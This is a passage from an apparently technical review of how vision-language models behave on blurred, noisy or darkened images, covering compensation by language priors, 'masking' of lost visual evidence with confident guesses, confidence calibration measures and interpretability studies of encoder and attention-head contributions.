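Arokiaraj and colleagues call the shifts after the connector comparable, and conclude that the encoder's output was corrupted whatever the outcome. In their account, the language model then amplified the false signal in the 38 photos and suppressed it in the photos where the encoder stage had failed. (The figures for those photos come from a random 50 of the 153.)

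The numbers fit this account poorly. In the supposedly amplified group, the shift shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754. The researchers also sorted the photos by how far the encoder-stage disturbance had succeeded, so the encoder's response partly determined which photos counted as resistant. These groups therefore can't show that the encoder played no part in the difference. The fairest comparison is between the two groups in which the encoder stage succeeded. Their final shifts were similar, at −3,754 when the model named the object and −3,232 when it didn't. The second group has only nine photos, but it shows no sign that the language model suppressed the false signal.

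Another result suggests a fault in the measurement. When the researchers supplied the first word of the intended description, the name of the absent object ranked 3,488th for all 200 photos, with and without the disturbance. They interpret this as a fixed property of the model. But the photos showed varied scenes, so one would expect at least small differences in rank. A simpler explanation is that this calculation never received the image. The ranks in the table come from a different measurement, but they deserve an independent check.

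Even if the ranks are right, the evidence is correlational. Arokiaraj and colleagues wanted to test whether replacing internal values changed the answer, but their software didn't allow it. Their disturbance was also designed to push the model towards one particular object, unlike fog or blur. A language model that could reject that false object would not necessarily be able to recover a real one obscured by fog.

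### Where knowledge can fill the gap

The best evidence of compensation on degraded photos comes from tests with objects in familiar places. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name the object in a marked area, such as a laptop on an office desk. In some photos, they had replaced the original object with another. Moderate noise over the object lowered accuracy from about 80% to 50% when the object was the original or another of the same kind, and from 40–50% to nearly zero when it was a different kind.

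The models failed even on the replacements that suited the scene well, so context seems to help mainly when the hidden object is the one people would guess first. Under stronger noise, the models named the original objects better when the rest of the scene was clear than when noise covered everything, which fits this explanation. The language model may not be the only source of this improvement, since the encoder also mixes information about the desk into the patches that show the laptop.

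Prior knowledge can also help a lot with reading ordinary text. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cleanly printed pages of English and of random letters. One of the models, DeepSeek-OCR, compresses a page into a small number of image tokens, with several settings for that number. The table gives the precision of its transcriptions in per cent.

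| | English | Random letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, fewest tokens | 88.0 | 19.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, more tokens | 95.2 | 42.1 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, most tokens | 97.9 | 61.7 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1 | 46.9 | 51.2 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 4.9 |

PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that recognises text in separate steps, did well on both real words and random letters, so the random letters were legible. The other models gained far more from real words, and DeepSeek-OCR gained most when it had the fewest image tokens. Part of the difference may arise because random strings are unusual output for a language model, even when the image is clear. Reducing the number of image tokens also only roughly approximates blur.

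Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, studied real blur in 8,398 images of text from 1,699 videos. They fine-tuned a model to read the text using its context. The fine-tuned model matched much larger models overall and beat them on text no more than 20 pixels high. A model can therefore learn to read degraded text better, although this result alone doesn't separate improvements in the encoder from better use of context.

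How much a model can recover depends on how many answers fit what is visible in the image. A smudge in the middle of "STOP" leaves only one likely word, but a smudged digit in a house number could be any of ten. Unless the neighbouring houses narrow down the options, the best guess is right about one time in ten. The same applies to serial numbers, one-off prices and the score on a scoreboard. If the blur has removed the digit from the image tokens and nothing else in the picture or the conversation reveals it, a larger language model can't recover it.

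## When the language model hides the damage with a plausible guess

A user asks an assistant to read a house number whose second digit is smudged in the photo. If the assistant answers "27" as fluently as it would for a sharp photo, the user can't tell that the 7 was a guess. This is masking, in which the language model gives a confident answer that hides the loss of visual evidence, even if the answer happens to be right.

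Masking concerns images that still show something, like the legible 2 beside the smudge. Whether the model detects that it has no usable picture, as with a blank image or pure noise, is a separate question.

### Telling a guess from a reading

Overall accuracy can't separate masking from compensation, but it helps to split the questions by whether the language prior favours the correct answer. The table does this for the earlier collection of seven tennis photos for every three of badminton. It gives the percentage accuracy of a model that always guesses "tennis" and of the ideal reader who combined the blurred photos with the prior by Bayes' rule.

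| | Tennis photos | Badminton photos | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tennis" | 100 | 0 | 70.0 |
| Ideal reader | 97.6 | 47.6 | 82.6 |

None of the guesser's overall score of 70% comes from the images, even though it looks like moderate robustness to blur. The ideal reader's 47.6% on badminton must come from the images, because the blind baseline there is zero.

The ideal reader also does much worse on badminton than on tennis, because it answers "tennis" whenever the evidence is weak, so a gap between the two groups doesn't prove masking. A model that masks the damage differs from the ideal reader in its confidence. On photos with weak evidence, the ideal reader's average confidence in "tennis" is 70%, which is how often that answer is right, while the masking model might still be 95% confident.

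Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* how much an average can conceal, although they used sharp pictures of optical illusions. GPT-5, now an old model, judged 91.7% of the classic versions correctly, but only 4.5% after the researchers altered the pictures so that the opposite answer became correct. The average of the two scores, about 48%, would look like guessing. Memory doesn't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5 also fell from 96.6% to 52.2% on matching pictures without the misleading patterns. When the Qwen models gave the same answer before and after the alteration, the researchers attribute this mainly to weak visual processing.

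Researchers also have to measure each model's prior, the answer it expects without seeing the picture, instead of assuming it. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a benchmark that pits pictures against common sense, examines the questions that models answer correctly without the picture. Some of these answers are lucky guesses. Others come from poorly worded questions such as "What color is the watermelon?", which has no clear prior because it could refer to the flesh or the rind. In the remaining cases, the model already expects the supposedly unusual answer, so for that model the question belongs with those whose pictures match the prior.

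The split matters less when the blind baseline (accuracy without the image) is very low, as it is in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. If the images for those questions were blurred, a correct answer would still nearly always need visual evidence.

Vankadaru and DuTell give good evidence that image damage can make a model rely on its prior. In their pictures of unlikely things, degrading the unexpected object could switch the answer to the expected one, but degrading an equal area elsewhere did not. It is rational to rely more on the prior when the relevant evidence weakens, so these switches count as masking only if the model's confidence fails to drop.

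### Confidence under noise

After their feature corrections recovered little accuracy, Piórczyński and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B is at least less confident when it answers RealWorldQA questions incorrectly. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

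The AUROC for confidence was 0.684 on clean images and 0.588 under severe Gaussian noise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.549 to 0.628 under noise. With this many questions, uninformative confidence would give a value between 0.460 and 0.541. Noise therefore weakened an already weak warning signal but did not eliminate it.

The noise also turned 168 right answers into wrong ones. On average, the model scored its wrong choice 0.258 higher than the correct option. If this is a difference in probability, as seems likely, the model might have given 55% to the wrong option and 29% to the right one, which is a clear preference but far from certainty. A wrong choice always scores higher than the right answer, so this gap would be more informative if compared with the model's lead on answers that stayed right.

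AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it would stay the same if noise halved the model's confidence in every answer. The fall from 0.684 to 0.588 shows that confidence became less useful for identifying errors, but not whether the model was overconfident on average.

A model's confidence can be uninformative even when the image is undamaged. Erol found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence on VQAv2 stayed at about 0.999, which leaves almost no room to distinguish good answers from bad. He calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer, and notes that for yes-or-no questions this partly measures fluency. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, a 2026 study of two models on realistically degraded images, concludes that their internal confidence, which most users don't see, reveals errors that their stated confidence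 doesn't.

Piórczyński and colleagues tried telling models that the image might be degraded. They instructed them to rely on shape, size, position and context instead of fine texture, and to answer as if the image were sharp. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy changed by −0.5 points for InternVL3-2B, +0.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and −0.4 for Ovis2-4B. In a typical test, the instruction changed only 48 of the 765 answers.

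Models are instructed here to give their best possible guess, so the test shows whether they can compensate on request but leaves open whether they would report that they can't read the image. Allowing "I can't tell" as an answer might reduce masking without improving accuracy.

### Questions that cannot reveal damage

On many benchmark questions, a model gives the same answer however bad the picture gets, because the evidence is still visible or the model can guess the answer from its prior. In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) removed such questions to build a test called Bench-C.

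They started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to three small models under 19 corruptions, each at five severities. If $\pi_k$ is the share of the five severities at which a model picks option $k$ out of $K$, its inconsistency on that question is

$$\frac{1-\sum_k \pi_k^2}{1-1/K}.$$

A model that picks A every time scores 0. With four options, a model that picks A three times, B once and C once scores $0.56/0.75\approx0.75$. The researchers averaged this score over models and corruptions and discarded every question with an average of 0. From the rest, they chose 849 for their inconsistent answers and varied content. The researchers acknowledge that answers therefore change more often on Bench-C than in ordinary use. The selection may also favour questions on which the small models were already guessing.

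Sui and colleagues then tested 13 larger models and compared how each one spread its belief over the options before and after corruption. If $p_k$ is the probability given to option $k$, the spread is

$$S=-\frac{\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log K}.$$

The spread is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when the options are equally likely. A model that gives one of four options 85% and the others 5% each has a spread of 0.42. If blur lowers the 85% to 70% and raises the others to 10% each, the spread becomes 0.68. The table shows what happened on average.

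| Answer on the clean image | Answer on the degraded image | Share of cases, % | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9 | +0.029 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0 | +0.106 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2 | +0.012 |

The models became less certain, but only slightly. How confident they were in the newly wrong answers follows from another of the study's measures, the distance between confidence and correctness. For a right answer with confidence $c$, this distance is $1-c$, and for a wrong answer it is $c$. When a right answer turned wrong, the distance grew by 0.679 on average, so

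$$c_{\text{degraded}}-(1-c_{\text{clean}})=0.679.$$

Confidence on the clean image can't exceed 1, so average confidence in the newly wrong answers was at least 68%. If confidence had not changed, that average would have been 84%. This is better evidence of masking than the fall in AUROC because it shows that models gave the new wrong answers with considerable confidence. But it can't show whether those answers came from the language prior or from misleading image features.

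Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was a better sign of the damage than Gemma3-12B's. Corruption lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11.5 points and raised its spread by 0.071, while Gemma's accuracy fell by 6.1 points and its spread rose by 0.011. On clean images, Gemma's spread was only 0.079, although it answered just 42.8% of the questions correctly.

Corruption turned a wrong answer into a right one in 4.8% of cases. A simpler explanation than compensation is that corruption makes the model switch answers, and a wrong answer that changes will sometimes become right. The published figures fit this well. Corruption changed about 23% of right answers and about 24% of wrong ones, and 41% of the wrong answers that changed became right. With four options, switching at random to another option would succeed a third of the time, and a model's second choice is probably somewhat better than random.

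As corruption got worse, the average improvement on originally wrong answers grew. The damage to originally right answers was larger, and it grew too. Sui and colleagues also interpret this as instability. Qwen2.5-VL-3B probably showed the same pattern on RealWorldQA. Its net loss under Gaussian noise was about 113 questions, but 168 right answers turned wrong, so about 55 wrong answers must have become right.

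### Blur that the encoder registers and the answer ignores

An answer might stay the same under blur because the encoder hardly registers the change. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested this with six models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. For each question, one program found the part of the image that the question asked about, and Zhang blurred that part heavily. If the program found nothing suitable, Zhang blurred the whole image. The measure of sensitivity compares the model's probabilities for the next word $w$ before and after:

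$$\text{VSI}=\sum_w p_{\text{clean}}(w)\log\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(w)}{p_{\text{blurred}}(w)}.$$

Zhang counts a model as insensitive to a question if this visual sensitivity index is below 0.05. By this standard, the models were insensitive to between 40% and 97% of the questions, depending on the model and which of three perception benchmarks it took. But the threshold is fairly high. A model whose confidence in "yes" fell from 90% to 80%, with the remaining probability on "no", would score about 0.04 and count as insensitive.

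To test whether the encoders detected blur, Zhang trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones, using 83 questions to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but the models' preferred next word changed on only 2–11% of the same questions. On questions to which Qwen3-VL-8B was sensitive, the probes were right 86–91% of the time and the answers changed more often.

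Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, gets a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 in every model, and concludes that the information doesn't get from the encoder to the output. The size of this gap means little, because a probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the small number of changed answers also follows from how Zhang chose the questions. The result for the other five models is more informative, because Zhang didn't use their responses to choose the questions.

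A more serious problem is that the probe detects blur, while the question is about something else. A person can notice that a photo is blurry and still correctly say that it shows a dog. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth where its answers were least sensitive and none wrong in the fifth where they were most sensitive. On MMVP, a test of visual details, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

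Insensitivity to blur alone therefore doesn't show masking. The cases closest to masking are answers that are wrong, confident and unaffected by blur. These made up about 25–30% of the least sensitive fifth on HallusionBench, a test of illusions and misleading charts. But the model was already wrong on the sharp images, so blur didn't cause these errors. They fit the high share of utilisation failures that Veikherman and colleagues estimated for clean photos. Training the probe to read the answer itself from the blurred image's features could help identify masking. If even a good probe failed and the model remained confident, its answer would probably be masking a real loss of visual information.

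### When sight and prior knowledge conflict

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the language model that supply prior knowledge. They showed five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object in the picture was and what colour it usually is. The models did much worse on the second question. They named the usual colour only 18–56% of the time, mostly because they reported the colour in the picture instead.

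For the main experiment, the researchers kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions as intended. They ran the model on each picture once with each question and copied the outputs of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, from one run to the other. This identified the 2.5–4.8% of heads that most affected the choice between the two colours, mainly in the second half of the network.

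Switching off the heads that promoted the choice changed 68–96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models use visual evidence by default and need these heads to override it with prior knowledge.

This seems to make masking less likely, but all the pictures were sharp. When darkness or blur removes the evidence, the visual route may carry little information. The heads may also respond partly to the word "usually", since the two runs differed only in the question, and a question about a blurred photo contains no such cue. When the researchers instead identified heads by varying the picture, switching those heads off changed 1.8–40.6% of answers about the picture, so in some models these answers were easier to disrupt than the main result suggests.

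Vankadaru and DuTell found a different set of heads, which carry information from the image. Removing these heads made the model answer from its prior. Strengthening them restored the answer supported by the image for only 12–33% of the pictures on which the model had followed its prior instead. The two studies are compatible if some heads carry visual evidence and others retrieve knowledge.

Repeating Lietzow's experiment with darkened pictures would help show whether the language model's prior overrides visual evidence or substitutes for missing evidence. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a blue strawberry in a darkened picture and answers "red". If it answers "blue" once the knowledge heads are switched off, usable evidence had survived the darkening and the prior overrode it. If it answers with an arbitrary colour instead, the prior was probably making up for missing evidence.

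### Damage to shape and texture

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, argue that explanations based on language priors don't account for how much corruptions differ. They say corruptions damage the perception of shape and of texture in distinct ways, so a model may mistake a dog for another animal with a similar outline or similar fur. *SDCD* (2026) suggests that encoders rely too much on the texture within individual patches and too little on overall shape. This imbalance, it argues, can produce false confidence in an object that isn't there, which means a confident error can start in the encoder.

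Qiu and colleagues' remedy needs no training. It makes two more versions of the image, one showing only edges and one cut into shuffled pieces. The first keeps the shape but removes most of the texture, and the second does the reverse. The model scores the possible answers for all three versions, and the method uses the differences to correct the scores for the original image. The table compares it with visual contrastive decoding (VCD), an earlier method that contrasts the image with a noisy copy to reduce reliance on priors. All the results are for LLaVA-1.5 on corrupted images.

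| | Objects named correctly under two corruptions, % | Captions with invented objects, % |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| VCD | 54.3 | 26.2 |
| Shape and texture method | 57.3 | 22.1 |

On naming objects, VCD gained 8.8 points and the new method gained 11.8, so most of the benefit didn't require treating shape and texture separately. On captions, VCD achieved less than a third of the new method's improvement. Neither comparison isolates the language prior, because the noise VCD adds also destroys texture. Qiu and colleagues also report gains on 1,153 questions about photos with real noise, blur, rain, snow or haze.

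The results without any correction support the claim that corruptions differ. LLaVA named 49.5% of objects correctly when the images had noise and then blur, but 25.1% when they had blur and then noise, assuming the researchers applied them in the order listed. The language model and its prior were the same in both tests, so the 24-point difference must come from what happened to the images.

Both accounts can be true at once. A corruption determines which visual evidence is lost or distorted, and the language model's prior can influence which answer the model gives. If noise hides a dog's fur but leaves a rough outline, the image may fit a dog, a wolf or a bear, and the prior will usually favour the dog.

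Comparing a wrong answer with the one the model gives without the image would help explain an individual error. If the model calls a noisy photo of a dog "wolf" but answers "dog" without the image, the error came from the image features rather than the language model's prior. If the photo shows a wolf and the model confidently answers "dog" both times, it is more likely that the prior masked the damage, although distorted features could also have pointed to "dog".
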